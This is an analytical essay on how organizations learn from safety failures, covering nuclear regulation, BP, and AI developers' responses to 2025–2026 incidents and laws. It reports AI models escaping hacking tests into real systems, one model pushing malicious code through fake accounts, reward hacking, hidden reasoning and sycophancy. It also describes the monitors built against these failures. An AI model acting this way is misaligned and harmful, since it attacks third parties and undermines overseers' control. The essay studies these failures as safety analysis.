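| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down | |
| August 1987 | Tells board members that little has changed | Questions the recovery plan | Submits a recovery plan |
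| September 1987 | Returns the plant to the lowest rating | Rejects the company's explanation at a public meeting | Blames problems mainly on the plant |

The NRC closed the plant after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Company investigators then heard allegations that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the months before, and that some had played video games.

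INPO had the technical competence to see that something was wrong more than two years before the shutdown. It told the right people, gave them details and came back to check. The company responded with improvement programs and new organization charts, but Austin admitted that these had not changed "the attitudes and the environment" at the plant. The NRC's written and private warnings in 1986 were no more effective.

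Even the shutdown produced mostly paperwork at first. INPO told the board committee that the recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to let the plant restart, but that the company's basic approach to running it "has not changed". In October 1987 the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were still telling him about problems when he had just reorganized.

By the end of January 1988 the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear staff and put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear program in charge of the site. Later that year it received the largest civil penalty the NRC had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988). New managers told the NRC commissioners they now understood that the culture at headquarters had to change too.

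The shutdown was costly in a way that a bad rating was not, and it lasted until the regulator was satisfied. But the NRC might have accepted the first recovery plan if it had judged only the document. Experienced operators from INPO and other utilities could tell that the plan did not address the main problem, and INPO told the company's directors, who had authority over the chief executive. In this case, the company's peers supplied the expertise that Posen expects from a maverick.

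Regulators can accept paperwork in place of changes in practice. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) reported that 76 high-priority safety improvements remained undone across at least 62 nuclear plants, although the NRC had declared some of the issues "resolved" as early as 1978. The group campaigns against government failures, so it had reason to present the numbers starkly. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), which is also critical of the NRC, says that NRC interventions restored a good safety culture at several plants. It criticizes the agency's internal culture, arguing that the NRC's own employees were afraid to raise problems.

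### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which companies keep their promises. They looked at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities that had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, or that had a poor compliance record, were less likely to follow through.

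The finding about threats seems to conflict with Peach Bottom, where only sanctions worked. Short and Toffel think an explicit threat can weaken a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Some scholars give a similar explanation for why carmakers seem to learn less from recalls the government orders than from voluntary ones. Another possibility is that a company facing punishment promises whatever will make the threat go away. Either way, a regulator should be wary of dropping a case in exchange for a promise. Peach Bottom's owner had to satisfy the NRC before it could restart the plant, so another promise was not enough.

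Inspecting a company's competitors as well reduces the advantage it can gain by skipping safety work. Self-regulation is least effective at the companies with the worst records, because they are the least likely to keep voluntary promises.

Competence may be the hardest condition to meet. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* argues that no government body could match the industry's knowledge of how plants run, so INPO adds something to the NRC. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission wanted an industry body modeled on INPO. Snow's *Spill panel* reported that the commission also wanted a government regulator with more technical expertise and political independence. Oil companies are harder to organize into such a body than nuclear operators because there are more of them, they use more varied technology and, like AI developers, they guard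 it from competitors.

### Injuries and catastrophes

Most of the strongest evidence in favor of inspections concerns falls, cuts and similar injuries, which are common enough to count. Catastrophes are not. Suppose that each workplace in the California study had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year. Over five years, the 409 inspected workplaces could expect

409 × 5 × 1/1,000 ≈ 2.0

catastrophes without inspections. If inspections prevented 9.4 percent of them, the expected number would fall to about 1.9, and no statistical test could detect the difference.

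Researchers also can't assume that a company with fewer injuries is less likely to have a catastrophe. The oil company BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. Over the same decade it had a series of serious accidents, including an explosion at its Texas City refinery in March 2005 that killed 15 people and injured more than 170. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the oil spill, explains that BP concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing slips and sprains, and neglected process safety, which includes maintaining equipment and analyzing how a whole plant might fail. In 2002, BP had considered replacing the equipment that later caused the explosion but decided against it, partly to save money.

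After Texas City, an outside panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker made ten recommendations, and an independent expert checked BP's progress every year. He reported that BP's American refineries had met nearly all their 2009 milestones on schedule, though he warned that much work remained. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people. The expert had monitored only refineries, so the blowout did not contradict his report. BP's recent safety record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent, but the lessons of Texas City had not reached the people drilling that well.

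A regulator that uses injury rates to choose where to inspect could miss such a company. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* notes that firms with low injury rates may be misreporting them or exposing workers to dangers that have not yet caused serious harm. Some of these dangers can be detected in other ways. A few weeks before the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, 46 percent of crew members surveyed on the rig said some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. INPO looked for similar signs at Peach Bottom and gave the plant its lowest rating for the way people worked there, although it had not had a major accident.

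## What AI developers changed after their own failures

AI developers have not had an accident like *Deepwater Horizon*, but the press has reported thousands of smaller failures of AI systems. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reported responses to such failures into types. It uses 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each. A language model listed the responses reported in each article, and the paper classifies those from 6,893 articles. Nearly all the other articles either reported no response or did not describe an AI incident.

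The classification has 32 types of response in eight categories. Most come from an earlier list of recommended safeguards. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine, partly because that list did not cover lawsuits, compensation or denial. The table shows how common some responses were among the classified entries, each of which could have several.

| Reported response | Lowest share in any database | Highest share |
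|---|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5% | 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% | 42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a system | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Compensation or limits on sales | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3% | 4.4% |

These figures are rough. When two people independently labeled 300 of the entries, they chose exactly the same labels for only 27 percent. News articles also cover lawsuits and fines more than engineering fixes, which companies rarely publish. They seldom cover companies that stay silent. Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies did what they announced, or whether it worked.

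A list of responses also cannot show what caused them. Suppose one company restricts a chatbot after it harms somebody, and the victim's family sues later. At another company, the family sues before the restriction. Both cases get the same two labels, but the lawsuit could have caused the restriction only in the second. Telling whether a company responded to the failure or to outside pressure requires knowing the order of events.

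### Three chatbot failures

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In a review published that week, the company said some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, and the update had done well in other tests and in a trial with users, so the company released it. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking future launches, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

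OpenAI started measuring flattery after customers pushed it to withdraw a flattering model in April 2025. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering answers had fallen from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to less than 6 percent. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who were attached to the old model protested. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers, even though it flattered more than twice as often as GPT-5.

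In the second case, a sixteen-year-old in California killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI on August 26. They alleged that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Earlier in August, after criticism of how ChatGPT treated users in distress, the company had changed how the chatbot answered personal questions and added reminders to take breaks. It introduced parental controls on September 29, five weeks after the lawsuit. In October, OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, a new version of the model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health.

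Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went through a similar sequence. A fourteen-year-old user died in February 2024, and his mother sued that October. The company then announced new protections and, according to Popchanovska and colleagues, reported recruiting more safety engineers and new managers for content policy and user safety. In November 2025, after more lawsuits and a federal inquiry, it stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This restriction went further than OpenAI's controls because it gave up part of the company's business.

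In both cases the main changes came only after the family sued over the death. This seems to favor the theory that outsiders have to force change, but a lawsuit may be both the first demand for change and the way a company first learns that a user has died.

The third company, Elon Musk's xAI, had several failures with its chatbot Grok. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The next day xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. It promised to publish those instructions, review changes to them and staff a monitoring team around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted praise of Hitler. This time xAI blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours. The new reviews and monitoring, whatever they consisted of, did not prevent the problem or catch it quickly.

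Around the start of 2026, users had Grok make sexualized pictures of real women and of children. Officials in several countries demanded that xAI, the company that makes Grok, stop this. xAI first limited the image feature to paying customers and then said it had blocked such edits of real people for everyone. Reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still get sexualized pictures of real people, even when they told it those people had not consented.

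### Tests that reached real targets

Developers also test how well their models can break into computers, because criminals might use them for that. For these tests, developers usually turn off the safeguards that customers get and give the model a target on a simulated network. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test, in the incident that affected Hugging Face. The disclosure led Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Claude had been told the tests were simulations with no internet connection, but the outside partner that built them had left them connected by mistake.

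The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it missed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which a model had broken into somebody's systems. Staff found the case about seven months later, in August, because they were collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

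Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed by the end of August. It paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused its own. Before restarting the tests, it built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and part of that training was still paused when it published the account.

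Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt new practices. Testers should run tests without internet access by default, check that the task can be solved, and monitor each run. They should also tell a model that it *should not* use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access, because a model told it has no access might mistake a real website for part of the simulation.

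From July 25 to 28, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It also used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits in its *Incident Report* (2026) that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

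AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic on July 28, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour. It published its report a week later and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor each test as it ran, and design its tests better. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made all three changes by October 1 and could resume most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

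The models' developers were slower to announce anything definite. On the day of the disclosure, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One of OpenAI's models had taken two of the 19 unauthorized actions AISI found. CTech reported that OpenAI promised to bring together other labs, national institutes and independent evaluators to improve their shared practices.

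Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. If he is right, the most important change was monitoring, which both AISI and Anthropic adopted.

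### Fixing the test and fixing the model

A better test environment can contain a model without changing its behavior. An October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the AISI test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar behavior in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

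Newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized that they were in a test. If they recognized the test, the improvement might disappear when a model thinks its actions are real. AISI therefore wants test environments to prevent harm however the model behaves.

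Anthropic's August account also describes smaller failures that came before the public ones. In February 2026, its staff saw signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing the task. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. The company also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

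In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks and put them back only after fixing them. In a separate security campaign that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in that campaign, especially those run by outsiders.

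To test whether checking the tasks mattered, the company also trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic had released, did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can do harm, but the danger is usually smaller because ordinary training contains a much smaller share of such tasks.

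Accident statistics can rarely show how an organization deals with failures it could have kept private. Here, Anthropic found problems, stopped work and moved staff, and it mentions no outside demand in its account. That supports the theory that organizations learn from failure. But Anthropic published the full account only after its public failures, when it had good reason to look careful. Companies that found similar problems and did nothing would not publish an account, so Anthropic's example is weak evidence of how common such learning is.

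### Dates and depth

The table compares five of these cases. A *repair* changes a product but little about how the company works, so it is shallower than a transfer of money or authority.

| Failure | First outside demand | Change | Evidence that it held | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 25, 2025 | Users complain within days | OpenAI withdraws it from April 28 and announces new launch rules that week | OpenAI measures flattery in August but restores GPT-4o for paying users | Repair and written policy |
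| Suicide of a ChatGPT user, April 2025 | Criticism by early August; lawsuit on August 26 | Break reminders in August; parental controls on September 29 | OpenAI's own measurements | Repair |
| Grok on South Africa, May 14, 2025 | Users and the press, almost at once | xAI promises reviews and monitoring on May 15 | Failed by July 8 | Written policy |
| Claude's break-ins, from January 2026 | None known before the search | Pauses, monitors and rules for partners by August 31 | Tests resume with the new controls | Money and authority |
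| AISI test, July 25–28, 2026 | None known before AISI stopped the test | Three changes by October 1 | Internet access no longer standard in October | Money and authority |

The hardest test of these changes is whether an organization keeps to them when they conflict with its other goals, and none has passed it yet. Anthropic's pauses came closest, because they delayed training at a company that competes to release better models. But they lasted only weeks, and Anthropic decided for itself when they could end. The new controls were also only a few months old by December 2026, whereas the Navy's submarine safety program visibly decayed only after about twenty years.

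The chatbot companies made their main changes after outsiders complained or sued, while Anthropic and AISI began theirs without any known outside demand. One likely reason is that fixing a leaky test environment takes time but doesn't reduce sales, whereas flattery and long emotional conversations help keep people using a chatbot. A company that reduces them may lose business to a rival, so it is more likely to wait until outside pressure makes delay harmful to its business.

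But Anthropic was under some outside pressure in July. The Record reported that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had already rattled policymakers, and many of Anthropic's employees had just signed a letter calling for a more careful pace of development. The company might have expected demands and acted first, as the US Navy may have done before Congress held hearings on the *Thresher*. It had also responded to another company's failure, as coal mines did after a disaster elsewhere in the state, and fear of the consequences may have been part of the reason in both cases.

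### Why breakdowns teach so little

A company can fix a fault quickly and still learn little from it if nobody records what went wrong. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in industry try to make AI fair, understandable and safe. In the earlier studies, most from before 2023, developers who tested for bias usually did so after a public incident or because a colleague kept pressing for it. Some said their organizations had told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Developers who follow that instruction will fix the fault that made the news and leave similar ones alone.

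Teams also often failed to document how they had built and tested a system, so other teams had trouble understanding it. The hospital nurses who borrowed linen from another unit similarly left their colleagues uninformed.

More recent studies describe regular procedures and specialized staff. Some teams keep databases of the failures that users report, and some employers include documentation in performance targets. But models change so quickly that records are hard to keep up to date, and it is often unclear who is responsible for them. Some practitioners worry that documentation is starting to be done for its own sake.

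The review also gives some support to the theory that outside pressure drives change. European practitioners were more aware of these issues and often mentioned the European Union's privacy law. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns. But awareness did not always lead to action. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often required fairness tests but rarely provided the experts or support to run them. Regulators in other industries have also found companies complying only on paper.

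Most of this evidence comes from what people told researchers about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Practitioners may have learned what a responsible company is supposed to say, so some of the apparent progress could be a change in how they talk rather than in what they do.

### Drift toward accepting warning signs

Barkett and colleagues give a more worrying reason why AI companies might not learn. They apply the *normalization of deviance*, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the *Challenger* disaster. When an organization departs from its own safety standard and nothing bad happens, people come to see the departure as normal and then make a slightly larger one. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest, because at each step the practice seems safe, given the record so far.

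They identify four causes of this drift and argue that all four are present at AI companies:

- **Pressure to produce.** Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous.
- **Confidence from past success.** Each model released without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one.
- **Divided knowledge.** Safety teams, product teams and executives work separately, so warnings may not reach the people who decide.
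- **Weak independent oversight.** Developers write the safety rules, carry out the tests and judge the results. Similarly, Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the federal regulator.

Their evidence comes from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two 737 MAX crashes, so it has a serious gap. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 900 of 1,000 organizations drift in this way, and 10 of the 1,000 suffer a disaster, including nine of those that drift. An investigator who looks only at disasters will find drift in nine out of ten and may conclude that it is the cause. But the risk is the same for both groups:

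9/900 = 1/100 with drift, and 1/100 without it.

The three disasters show that drift can precede a disaster, but finding out whether drift makes one more likely would require a comparison with organizations that had no disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in all five industries it covered, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. If drift is that common, finding it at an AI company is not enough to predict a disaster there.

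The incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide a small test because they weren't selected for ending in catastrophe. There was a good deal of drift before the failures. AISI kept relying on a judgment it had made about weaker models. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer. In earlier reports on its models, Anthropic had also described self-serving reasoning and recklessness, the two faults it later blamed for Claude's break-ins. Much like the engineers who doubted *Challenger*'s seals, the OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had an impression of danger, while the other side had good test results.

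The responses to the incidents fit the theory less well. After hot gas burned a shuttle seal in 1981, NASA kept flying and later raised the amount of damage it would accept. AISI and Anthropic instead treated their incidents as serious failures, even though they found no catastrophic harm, and they stopped the tests and tightened the rules. At least in these two organizations, drift did not continue until a disaster. xAI comes closer to the pattern that Barkett and colleagues fear, although poor engineering could also explain its repeated failures.

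AI developers may also get more warnings than NASA did. The shuttle flew only a few times a year. AISI ran its test 122 times in one exercise and found unauthorized actions in ten runs, and Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for more cases. Repeated small failures give an organization many chances to correct itself, if someone is watching for them and has the authority to stop the work.

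Deviance is also harder to define in AI, which has no equivalent of NASA's design standard for its seals. Open internet access was common practice in AI testing, and Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though it should have had purpose-built monitoring. Barkett and colleagues point out that in a new field, common practice becomes the standard because there is no other. That makes their theory hard to refute, since any common practice that later proves dangerous can count as deviance that people had come to accept.

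A better test would use a warning sign chosen in advance. Anthropic, for example, could publish how many flagged training tasks its reviewers dismiss before each release, and how many of those tasks later prove flawed. If the share of wrongly dismissed warnings rises as a release date approaches, the company's review standards are slipping, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

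## What AI developers changed under pressure from governments, rivals and staff

AI developers have also changed their safety practices without first having an incident of their own. Governments passed laws, competitors published policies that others copied, and employees signed letters or resigned. These changes help distinguish responding to pressure from learning from one's own failure. Several came soon after the break-ins of July 2026, which makes them harder to interpret.

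### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California's first bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, SB 1047, would have required developers to take safety measures before training a large model, be able to shut it down, and pay for an independent audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law with none of these requirements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators had weakened SB 53 after the tech industry lobbied them.

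SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. These include any risk that could kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a report before releasing the model. Large developers write their own frameworks, and the state can fine them for breaking the law.

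New York's RAISE Act was stricter as first passed. It banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the legislature addressed her concerns by bringing the act closer to California's law. However, New York added an office that can write further rules.

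The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model in Europe. A company can show that it complies by following the Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code is stricter than the American laws in that it normally requires a developer to have independent evaluators test its riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

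| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

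SB 53's largest fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company with the law's heaviest duties.

The first visible result was that companies published more documents. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, before any other major company. It explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that much of the plan came from practices it had followed for years. OpenAI published a similar document in May 2026 that matched its practices to SB 53 and the European code. Nolan, in *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, observes that the document committed OpenAI only to what it already claimed to do.

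The European code probably changed OpenAI's policy on one point. In April 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers that its main safety policy tracked. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, and OpenAI's document of May 2026 covers it again. This change in written policy doesn't show how thoroughly OpenAI tests for manipulation.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company disclosed the break-in although California's SB 53 did not require it to. The following month OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The failure changed what the company wanted from legislators, although the amendment would also bind its rivals, which may have made it easier to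 support.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law's modest demands. It argues that legislators who act early may entrench bad rules because AI changes so fast, so they should first make companies produce evidence about the risks and give officials the power to check it. Stricter laws can follow. This plan is reasonable if the evidence reaches the state, but the law's reporting rules did not cover the most informative incident of its first year.

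### The White House accord

The Trump administration at first opposed regulating AI. The President scrapped his predecessor's order on AI oversight on his first day back in office. His adviser David Sacks called "unnecessary regulation" the "biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN, 2026).

In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this pushed the administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June the President signed an order that led to a voluntary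 framework for reviewing frontier models. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition complained that the framework was confidential.

Most of this sequence fits Posen's account. Political leaders left the companies alone while the danger seemed small and paid more attention once it grew. But the information that alarmed them came from Anthropic itself rather than from a maverick expert.

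On September 29, after the summer's break-ins, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published five. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

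Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety teams and outside evaluators, so they would need to do little to meet the first deadlines. The accord may matter more for a company like Nvidia, which has had less reason to build a safety team.

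The accord also revived the idea of audits, which California had dropped. SB 1047 would have required them annually, but legislators left them out of SB 53. A year later six companies accepted auditors without a law. By then there had been public break-ins, and the White House was considering binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies may have agreed in order to shape or avoid those rules, as Gallo's officers did when they sensed that politicians were about to intervene.

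### The Pentagon dispute

Governments can also press a company to give up a safety practice. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left the military wide freedom.

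Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their companies to resist the military's demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still made its deal with the military.

Courts have ruled differently on the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

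Posen's theory assumes that politicians who intervene want a better doctrine than the officers do. In this dispute, the outsiders wanted fewer restrictions, and a competitor was ready to supply what Anthropic would not. Anthropic kept its restrictions and went to court, although a company would be expected to give way under those conditions. This is one of the few examples in AI of a company keeping a safety practice despite known harm to its business. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's app download charts in the following days, so some customers evidently valued the refusal, or at least noticed it.

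### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them, as quoted by PC Gamer. OpenAI published a draft framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic and traces rules in California, New York and Europe partly to these frameworks.

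Other companies appear to have emulated Anthropic's safety framework, but governments were also asking for frameworks and gave the companies a deadline. Britain requested safety policies from the leading developers before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Nobody can say how many would have copied Anthropic without the summits.

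### The clauses about competitors

The frameworks soon included exceptions based on what rivals did. In a footnote to its 2024 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI gave its exception more prominence in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm that the risk had changed before making any adjustment, and to announce the adjustment.

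In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the measures the company will take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. They also apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The table shows what Anthropic has promised in each situation.

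| | Every relevant competitor can show strong safety measures | Some competitor can't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The same |
| The race is close | Delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs | No promise to delay |

Even the first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The bottom right cell is the most dangerous situation and probably the most likely, because several companies are releasing similar models within weeks of one another. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover.

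Anthropic's reason is that the public is exposed to the risk from all developers together. If a careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. An example with invented numbers shows how much this argument has to assume. Suppose that five companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

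1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent.

If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8 percent.

The pause would do no good only if it made the other four more dangerous. At 2.5 percent each, the total would be

1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 9.6 percent,

which is where it started. A pause must therefore make every rival about a quarter more dangerous before it becomes pointless. If the company that stops is only half as dangerous as the others to begin with, an eighth is enough. Anthropic may have that much influence on its rivals, but its policy contains no estimate of it.

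Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz examines how far Anthropic had gone back on its word. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the changes inside the company, replied that the specific commitments had been a mistake from the start and that public goals would work better. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

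Barkett and colleagues would ask whether such revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. Anthropic's own log of changes makes it possible to check.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines left teams little time to improve the tests |
| March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups |
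| May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The threats in question depend little on theft by a few employees |
| February 2026 | General promise to pause removed | Overall risk depends on other developers too |
| April 2026 | An oversight trust can demand outside review of risk reports | None given |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

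Anthropic attributes most of the revisions to its experience running the policy, and some of them made the policy stricter. It cites competition only for the February 2026 change, but that change removed the promise that would have burdened it most. The company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it made the change in anticipation of its rivals' behavior. These explanations are Anthropic's own, and a company under commercial pressure could find a technical reason for almost any change.

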